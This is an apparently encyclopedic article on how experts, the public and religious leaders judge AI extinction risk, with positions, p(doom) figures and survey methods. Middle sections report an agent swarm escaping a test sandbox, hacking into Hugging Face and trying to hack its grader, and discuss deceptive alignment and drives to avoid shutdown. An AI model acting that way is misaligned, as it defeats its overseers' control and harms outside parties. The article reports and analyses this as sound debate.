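# Extinction threat or social disruption: how experts, the public and religious leaders see the risk from AI

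## Three positions on the risk from AI

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) fall broadly into three groups. Some expect it to kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Others think such an outcome is possible but preventable through research, law or slower development. A third group worries mainly about harms with more precedent, such as lost jobs, disinformation, surveillance, war and the concentration of power. The disagreement began among specialists, and voters, heads of government and churches have joined it since 2023.

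In this debate, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms all humans at most intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that is about as capable as people across most of those tasks, but definitions vary and surveys often give none. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander counts a system as AGI if it is intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and he gives that a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Others reserve the term for a single system that can do every economically valuable task. Two people who name the same year for AGI may therefore be forecasting different events.

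Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals and values its makers or users intend. A misaligned system does what its design or instructions call for, but these don't match what people wanted. Misalignment therefore differs from an ordinary malfunction, in which the system fails to work as designed, and from misuse, in which someone means harm.

Opinions can be sorted fairly well by what harm a person fears, how likely they think it is, how soon they think it might come, and what they want done about it. People who hold the doomer position fear an existential catastrophe, think it probable if companies keep building advanced AI as they do now, and usually want them to stop. (Critics use "doomer" as a jibe, though some who hold the view accept the label.) People who hold the safety-focused position also fear an existential catastrophe but think it avoidable with enough research,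 rules or time. People who hold the disruption-focused position put social harms first, whatever they think about extinction.

### How the dispute became public

Early in 2023 the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others who work on AI ethics objected that the letter focused on hypothetical future threats and ignored present misuse, according to The Indian Express article *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

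The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, followed in May 2023 with a one-sentence statement. Universo Abierto's *Uno de los «padres» de la IA afirma que la preocupación* (2023) gives the text in Spanish: reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people in the field signed. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the best-known popular case for the doomer position. The statement gave no probability, date or remedy, so people who agreed on little else could sign it. It also brought the word "extinction" to a public that had mostly encountered AI as a chatbot. In a Yale survey of chief executives from the same weeks, reported by Universo Abierto citing CNN, 34% of respondents thought AI could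 destroy humanity within ten years and 8% within five.

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In January 2026 he complained that talk of doom had peaked in 2023 and 2024 in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", and that talk of opportunity had since crowded out discussion of the real threats. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

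That July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped a poorly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The breach injured nobody and did little economic damage. On September 9, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he had quit. In a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva reprinted as *We must slow the pace*, he accuses both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. Anthropic replied that it had always been open about the risks and had built some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. According to the Indian Express, Coxon puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

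Three days later Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him, Musk posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work. Christian (2026) reports in *Experts* that by late September close to 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22 that he planned to encourage AI, "not rein it in". Pollsters soon began asking Americans for their views on these events.

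### The doomer position: Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American non-profit, and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their central claim is that humanity loses control of superhuman AI by default. Engineers train a modern model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the finished system has. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good scores in training are compatible with many different goals, most of them unintended, and that a superintelligence with goals even slightly off would not need people and would be easily able to wipe them out. They add that its makers could not learn from the mistake, because nobody would be left to try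 again.

Yudkowsky and Soares think death is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, but they also think it is not too late to refrain. An unconditional p(doom) combines how dangerous the technology would be with how likely it is to be built, so a low figure could come from someone who trusts the technology or from someone who distrusts it completely but expects governments to ban it.

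They decline to predict when superintelligence will arrive. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, they recall that the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the US government about atomic weapons in 1939 without knowing that the first would be ready in six years. They also give evidence that forecasters have tended to guess too late. Forecasts on the site Metaculus put the first "truly general AI" in 2049 as of 2021, in 2037 as of 2022, and in 2033 as of 2023. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached it in July of that year. These cases undercut confidence that superintelligence is far off, but they are not evidence that it would be lethal, a claim that rests only on the argument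 about goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt to AI. The Decoder, in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, quotes Yudkowsky calling anything short of a treaty that shuts AI down "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". The pair consider job losses and deepfakes real but secondary problems. Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, advises people worried about extinction against campaigning on these issues instead, partly because listeners notice the insincerity and partly because a law that deals with deepfakes does nothing about superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes incrementalists who share the fear of extinction but think moderate language helps them keep access to government, industry and universities.

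One can support the remedy without sharing the two authors' certainty. The reviewer in another *Book Review*, on a mirror of the forum LessWrong, is less confident than they are and amends the title to "everyone (probably) dies", but still concludes that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would be highly unwise.

### The safety-focused position: Amodei

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) names three kinds of harm: loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Two developments persuaded him that companies must slow down. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of building the next AI. He thinks this began to speed up progress drastically around summer 2026 and could outpace anyone's ability to understand the results. The second is the Hugging Face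 breach. By his account, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

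He opposed a pause in 2023 but has since changed his mind. At the time, it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time, and the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack, so researchers can study those failures directly. He believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

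Here he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares. More time would help a great deal if lessons from today's models carry over to much stronger ones, but a year or two would make little difference if a superintelligence would fail in ways that weaker systems never do. Experiments on present models cannot settle this, because the question is about systems that do not exist yet.

His plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators the same ongoing access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, adds that he wants to keep advanced chips from China so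 that the United States does not lose its lead because of a slowdown. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still calls a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

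Amodei dislikes the question of how likely disaster is. In the sequel he argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and he rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of catastrophe. The French site Developpez, in *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, nonetheless attributes to him a figure of 10 to 25% for "very dark" scenarios, a looser category than extinction. He runs one of the companies in the race and was preparing to take it public when he wrote, so critics suspect him of advertising his product's power or of seeking rules that would burden smaller rivals. Coxon, by contrast, complained that Anthropic was acting too recklessly given the dangers its own staff believed in.

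### The disruption-focused position: Narayanan and Kapoor

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main rival view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect profound effects that unfold over decades. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and then organisations and laws change to make good use of them. Each stage can move only so fast. Electric dynamos brought little measurable gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factories had to change their whole layout before electric power made them more productive. Early figures on generative AI show a similar gap. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but that use came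 to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

From this, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, which leaves many points at which to intervene. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the real risk may be zero and research can help to find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already settled, and further measurement could reveal the answer. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because it reflects events that have not happened yet.

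Narayanan and Kapoor also reply to the fear that an AI will take its orders too literally. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of anything important. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a sufficiently capable system would behave well until it had power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that leading models already show some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem that defenders can address by examining the system's internals and using other AI to detect deception.

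"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, the harms that matter most are entrenched discrimination, heavy job losses in particular occupations, inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. Its remedy is resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb shocks. Many of the measures it proposes, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would also suit the other camps. They would not favour its proposal to make powerful AI widely available, including through openly released models. The paper supports this policy to keep power from concentrating in a few hands, but concedes that it could make a superintelligence harder to contain.

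The main reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of the essay's theses, including the slow spread of advanced AI and the decision to give "speculative" risks a lower priority. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, which imagines superintelligence arriving within a few years. Events in 2026 also challenge the essay. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and admitted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. A year later Amodei announced that it was starting to happen. Narayanan and Kapoor have a defence, since they think AI's power is limited by institutions and the physical world, and that a cleverer design cannot remove those limits. The Hugging Face breach is harder to reconcile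 with the essay, because it arose from a test, before anyone had deployed those agents for a customer, and still reached an outside company.

### Those who put the risk near zero

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks. In June 2023 he called the idea of AI threatening humanity absurdly ridiculous, and according to Developpez, he still puts the probability of an existential catastrophe close to zero. He argues that language models have no understanding of the physical world and no common sense, so making them larger will not produce superintelligence. He also argues that the urge to dominate is a product of human evolution and not an inherent part of intelligence.

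LeCun says he is "not at all" worried about extinction. His latest statements come from an interview with Fortune around the start of October 2026, retold in Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*. He says the agents that broke into Hugging Face did exactly what their instructions asked, and that OpenAI's test environments were leaky and horribly designed. This contradicts Amodei, who says nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets. The two accounts may be closer than they sound, because an agent instructed to score well is, in a sense, following instructions when it attacks the program that scores it. But a system that follows instructions and produces what nobody wanted is a standard example of misalignment, so LeCun's description, even if correct, doesn't remove the worry. It does suggest that better containment would have stopped this breach. Perfil also notes that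 LeCun has a stake of his own, since he left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is building an alternative to language models.

He dismisses the extinction threat, but he does not champion the disruption-focused view either. TVN24 reported in May 2026, in *Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy*, that he called it absurdly stupid to think AI will eliminate 20% of jobs. He instead fears bad regulation, which he thinks would stifle openly shared AI and give control to a few giant companies.

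### How the four questions come apart

LeCun shares Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about concentrated power but rejects the fear of mass unemployment that often goes with it. Other people combine the answers in more unusual ways. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction, but in an endorsement that Soares reproduces, he calls the book's proposals for global guardrails worth serious consideration. The philosopher Toby Ord, interviewed in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, expects transformative AI in about a decade, later than many in the industry do, and still argues that a ban on superintelligence is possible.

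So a person can put extinction at 5% and worry most about jobs. She may think layoffs are nearly certain and coming soon, or that her vote and her union can do something about layoffs but not about a rogue superintelligence. Her priorities are wrong by a common method in AI safety, which multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability. A 5% chance of a loss of size U counts as 0.05 × U, and if U is the death of everyone, along with every life that might have followed, the product is far larger than for any number of lost jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, see no sense in putting such probabilities through a formula. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes or a precise model of future ones, so experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. To record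 this person's view, a survey would have to ask for both her probability of extinction and her main concern.

### Why anyone asks religious authorities

Religious authorities, meaning people or bodies that speak for a religious institution, have no special knowledge of how AI models work. Some say so themselves or through their advisers. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist in the Vatican's working group on AI ethics, told Christian that the people closest to the technology know best what it can do and that their judgement on a slowdown deserves respect. A bishop who follows that advice is passing on what engineers have told him about how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it might come.

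Churches and other religious bodies claim a different kind of expertise, in what a human being is and what people owe one another. Beliefs about these questions affect which harms count. Someone who believes that work is part of human dignity, for example, will see mass unemployment as a harm even if the state replaces every wage. Religious bodies also reach audiences that few AI researchers can. The Catholic Church alone has more than a billion members. People arguing about AI already use religious vocabulary, too. *Building God, Fearing Doom* (Woodward, 2026) describes a theology of sorts in Silicon Valley, in which some hope AI will overcome death and others see something like the end times. Clergy have long experience with both ideas and some reason to object when engineers adopt them.

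## The AI Impacts surveys: asking researchers how likely extinction is

Engineers disagree about the probability of a catastrophe, so church leaders who defer to them won't get a single answer. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, with nearly the same questions each time. The median answer of 5% comes from a very wide spread and covers outcomes other than extinction, though news reports often present it alone as the chance that AI wipes out humanity.

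### Who takes part and what they answer

AI Impacts defines an expert as anyone who has recently published at a leading AI research venue. In 2022 it invited authors from two conferences and got 738 replies. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), run that October, drew on five conferences and a journal. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. According to its *FAQ* on methods, the team paid people to take part, sent many reminders, and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about risk would not be more likely to reply. A larger survey from University College London had a response rate of 4%.

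Two kinds of question in the surveys mention extinction. One, the outcome question, is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents give a probability for each of five long-run effects HLMI could have on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of "extremely bad".

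In the direct question, respondents estimate the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent is randomly assigned one of three versions. The general version is about how likely future advances in AI are to cause such an outcome. The loss-of-control version is about how likely it is to result from humans' inability to control advanced AI systems. The hundred-year version adds a time limit to the general one. At least 95% of respondents answered some version of each kind of question. Some readers concluded that most people had skipped the hundred-year version, but only about a quarter of respondents were assigned it.

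An answer to the direct question is close to a p(doom), but it doesn't distinguish a future in which everyone dies from one in which people survive without power. Grace lists this among the survey's real weaknesses. She sees some evidence that literal extinction is only a small part of what respondents have in mind, because some wrote in other risks and AI researchers, in her experience, tend to express more concern about other things. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, leaves out disempowerment.

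### From 2016 to 2023

The numbers of researchers in the table come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the medians up to 2023 from its FAQ. The 2024 median and the dates for HLMI come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, a 2026 report on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

| Year of survey | Researchers | Median probability of extinction or similar | Year in which HLMI reaches a 50% chance |
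|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% (outcome question only) | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% (general version) | 2042 |

Researchers' views have always been mixed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that in 2016 their median probability was 20% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one. In 2023, AI Impacts found that 68% thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to turn out well than badly, though nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

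TIME reported that a majority of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or something similarly severe. According to VentureBeat, close to 58% considered extremely bad outcomes a "nontrivial possibility". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that 37.8% to 51.4% gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on the question.

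The median was 5% on the outcome question and on the general and hundred-year versions, but 10% on the loss-of-control version. These forecasts are inconsistent, because a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI can't be more probable than one caused by AI in any way. Each person saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers here. The loss-of-control version may have drawn higher estimates because a disaster is easier to picture when its cause is named.

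The gap may also look bigger than it is because people favour round numbers. When many answers are exactly 5% or exactly 10%, a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The paper's figures fit this explanation. In a passage that IFLScience quotes, the share of respondents at 10% or above ranges from 41.2% to 51.4% across the three direct versions. The median is 10% once that share passes half, and it can be 5% when it is a few points lower.

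### The fourth wave

AI Impacts ran its fourth wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people who should not have been invited. On the general version of the question, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across the 1,489 answers to all three versions, the mean was 18.2%, with 51% of respondents giving at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%.

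The mean is nearly twice the median because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 55%. The median, or middle answer, is 10%, and the mean, or sum divided by five, is 18.2%. If the most worried researcher moves from 55% to 95%, the mean rises to 26.2% and the median stays at 10%. Low answers can't offset this because nobody can answer below 0%. The median therefore describes a typical respondent better, while the mean also reflects how worried the most worried respondents are. Reporters mix the two up. IFLScience, for example, called the 2023 median of 5% a mean.

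Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, stresses how widely the answers varied. A quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, with some as high as 100%. He argues that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that on this question the field "can't agree on anything". He is right that there is no consensus figure, but because only about a quarter answered 25% or more, at most a quarter can think an existential catastrophe probable, as doomers do. About half gave 10% or more, far above Yann LeCun's estimate of close to zero. It isn't possible to tell from these answers alone how many respondents belong to the safety-focused or the disruption-focused camp.

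The median answer to the general version of the question doubled between 2023 and 2024, from 5% to 10%. Opinion may have shifted less than this suggests, because the share of respondents who answered 10% or higher was already between 41% and 51% in 2023 and was 51% in 2024. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so part of the rise may come from a change in who replied.

Expectations about timing moved more clearly. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) reported a 50% date for HLMI that was 37 years away, and by the end of 2024 it was 18 years away. But these dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the fourth wave, the 50% date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than for HLMI. Yet machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job too. The researchers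 who ran the survey say differences in definition and wording may explain part of the gap, but they don't know why it is so large.

The answers were about 21 months old when published, so they predate the Hugging Face breach and the calls for a slowdown that followed. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. A few of them have given estimates elsewhere. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes filmed interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at the first two, puts the chance of extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he finds absurdly high. Palisade admits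 that it found the interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a more recent and much smaller poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers between October 1 and 9, 2026. Of these, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Most respondents, however, thought the main dangers were how people might use AI and what its spread could do to society.

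Only 9.7% expected AI's long-run effect to be extremely negative, and 48.5% expected it to be good. These figures are compatible with those of AI Impacts, because a researcher who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe and an 80% chance of prosperity will answer "good" when asked what she expects, but still count among the worried when AI Impacts asks for a probability. Almost four in ten in the Cybernews poll wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), apparently writing about the same poll in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it.

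### Objections to the questions

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected complaints about the 2023 wave. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of them come from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist one day, which not every researcher believes, and he thought almost any answer to these could be used to support an alarming conclusion.

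This is a fair description of the outcome question, which assumes HLMI will exist. It fits the direct question less well, because respondents who don't expect HLMI can answer zero. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, while 41% to 51% gave at least that chance to extinction or disempowerment. If the assumption had pushed the figures up, one would expect the outcome question to have the higher figures.

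A broader form of Dietterich's complaint is that merely asking about extinction makes it seem a real possibility. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. The 2023 wave covered eleven such scenarios, and for each one, at least a third of participants thought substantial or extreme concern was justified. Respondents therefore could and did express other worries, though the wording of the extinction questions could still have had some effect.

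Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He called the questions baseless speculation because they don't specify how humanity would die, what the AI could do or when it would exist. He also fears that such vague ideas distract from urgent present problems. The missing mechanism is a good reason to distrust the precision of the answers, but it's less clear that a more specific question would lower the estimates. The loss-of-control version partly specifies the cause, and its median was higher.

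Other critics suspect that worried people were keener to reply. AI Impacts has received money from groups tied to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. Her data are a better defence. Only 10.3% of respondents called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest. The median answer to the direct question was also 5% among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, so unusually worried researchers can't have produced the 2023 median.

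The check doesn't cover people who were never invited. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, points out that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, FAccT and AIES. She was invited herself but ignored the invitation, as she does most requests for extra work from strangers, and she suspects that the replies come disproportionately from junior people who get less email. AI Impacts can defend its figures as the opinion of researchers who published at six technical venues, but that group may not represent "AI experts" as a whole. The choice of group affects the result if people who study present harms consider extinction less likely.

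### Researchers as forecasters

Even a perfect sample would not show whether the respondents know anything about the question. Dietterich doubts that most of them do a careful risk analysis before answering, and he would rather see money go into research on each risk and benefit. Gizmodo quotes a similar caution from the survey paper, that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth".

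Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough, but she defends the survey because it disproves a claim people used to make, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If true, that would have been a good reason for the public to relax. She adds that governments can't avoid guessing, since a decision to speed up or regulate a technology rests on a guess about its benefits and harms. She thinks that, without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

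Her argument is good support for the claim that concern is widespread among researchers, but it doesn't make 5% or 10% a measurement of the risk. An experiment she discusses suggests that such numbers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Karger and colleagues (2023) gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The resulting probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower.

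Grace doubts that her respondents say 5% when they mean something tiny. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would pick 0 or 1, and many people gave answers far above 5%. She also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures. If the figures were an accident of the format, one would expect reflection to lower them. These are good reasons to think that respondents mean a risk worth worrying about, but they don't show that the format has no effect on AI researchers' answers. The next wave could test this by giving some of them the "1 in X" format.

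### Asking people who work on existential risk

Leaders in AI safety give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small private meeting for people who lead work on such risks, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who allowed publication of their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, compared with 10% and 18% for the researchers in AI Impacts' fourth wave. All 59 gave at least 5%, and nine gave 70% or more. A quarter of the researchers had given 1% or less.

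Differences in date and wording may account for part of this. The summit survey came 14 months later, after a period of fast progress. Its question has a deadline, which should lower the answers, but it doesn't require disempowerment to be as severe as extinction, which should raise them. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, but added that such a future might not be bad.

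Selection probably matters more. People who think the risk is negligible are unlikely to make a career of preventing it, and even less likely to attend such a summit. The organisers warn that their sample leans towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserve attention. The median could therefore be higher because people who study the subject closely become more worried, or because people who are already worried choose to study it.

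The attendees also expected AGI early. Their median date for a system able to take over more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy was 2033. Those who expected it sooner tended to see more danger, but the correlation was weak (−0.25, where 0 means no linear relation and −1 a perfect negative one).

When the organisers asked which problems should get more or less of the field's resources, 73% of respondents wanted more for the danger that a group of people uses AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. The average answer leaned slightly towards less for takeover by a misaligned AI. Respondents were judging changes to the current division of money and effort, not ranking the dangers. Still, people who think extinction quite likely also worry about concentrated power, a central concern of the disruption-focused position.

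### Field's survey: does knowledge make people worry?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these different estimates. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. Two thirds were academics and 16% worked in industry. Another 9%, or about ten people, were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the same Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's study.

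Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People in the cluster that Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" tend to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own (37% of the whole sample agreed), that we can always switch off a badly behaved AI (35%) and that talk of catastrophic risk is generally overstated (43%). People in the other cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", tend to believe that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control (51%) and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77%). The clusters overlap. Since 77% think researchers should be concerned and 43% think the risks are overstated, at least a fifth of the sample must think both. These views are compatible, because an exaggerated risk can still deserve some attention.

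Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue some of the same intermediate goals whatever their final goals are. For example, a system built to prove theorems and one built to run a warehouse have different final goals, but both would fail if someone switched them off, and both could do more with extra computing power. Each therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, even though nobody gave it those aims. Someone who accepts this argument will doubt that an advanced AI would let people turn it off.

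In his abstract, Field reports that 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but his detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. Participants who knew the concept better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so differences in one answer account for about 5% (−0.23 squared) of the variation in the other.

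Other gaps in the data are larger. Among participants familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 26 participants were familiar with the term, so the 15% is roughly four people.

Based on these patterns, Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His experiment gives this idea little support. Participants read one of four short texts, three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI, and then rated the statements again. Their views moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. However, reading one short text is far less exposure than months of study, and only 87 people completed this stage,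 so he could have missed a modest effect.

Selection could produce the same correlation, because people who fear AI may join the safety field and learn its terms afterwards. The safety researchers knew the vocabulary and were far more worried than anyone else. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Even ten such researchers can shift a correlation in a sample of 111. In Grace's much larger survey, researchers who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, which is another reason to doubt that ignorance explains most of the scepticism. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to follow the same people from before they studied AI safety until well afterwards.

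Some of the disagreement is also about AI itself, and learning safety vocabulary would not remove it. In Field's sample, the safety researchers mostly thought that existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI (average 3.57), while the academics mostly did not (average 2.40). An academic can understand instrumental convergence and still not see it as urgent, because she doesn't expect today's methods to produce a system with the abilities the argument assumes.

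## The University College London survey: asking researchers what worries them most

AI Impacts and Field both asked researchers to respond to statements or questions about catastrophe. A team at University College London (UCL) instead asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of those who answered, 3.4% mentioned existential risk. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense and worry mainly about how people will use it. The 3.4% figure and the 5% median from AI Impacts measure different things, so both could be right.

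### Who answered

The UCL team works in science and technology studies, which examines how research and society shape each other. Nobody keeps a list of all AI researchers, so the team built one from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. It collected 43,325 papers that authors had filed under four AI headings between January 2020 and February 2024, found 165,226 names on them, and emailed a random sample of 99,516 of these people. The survey ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024. Recipients got two reminders and no payment.

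Of the 7,595 people who started the survey, 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses, keeping only completed surveys from people who had ticked the consent box. About 77% of these respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the other 23% in industry or the public sector. They came from 92 countries, led by the United States (25%), Britain (11%) and China (8%).

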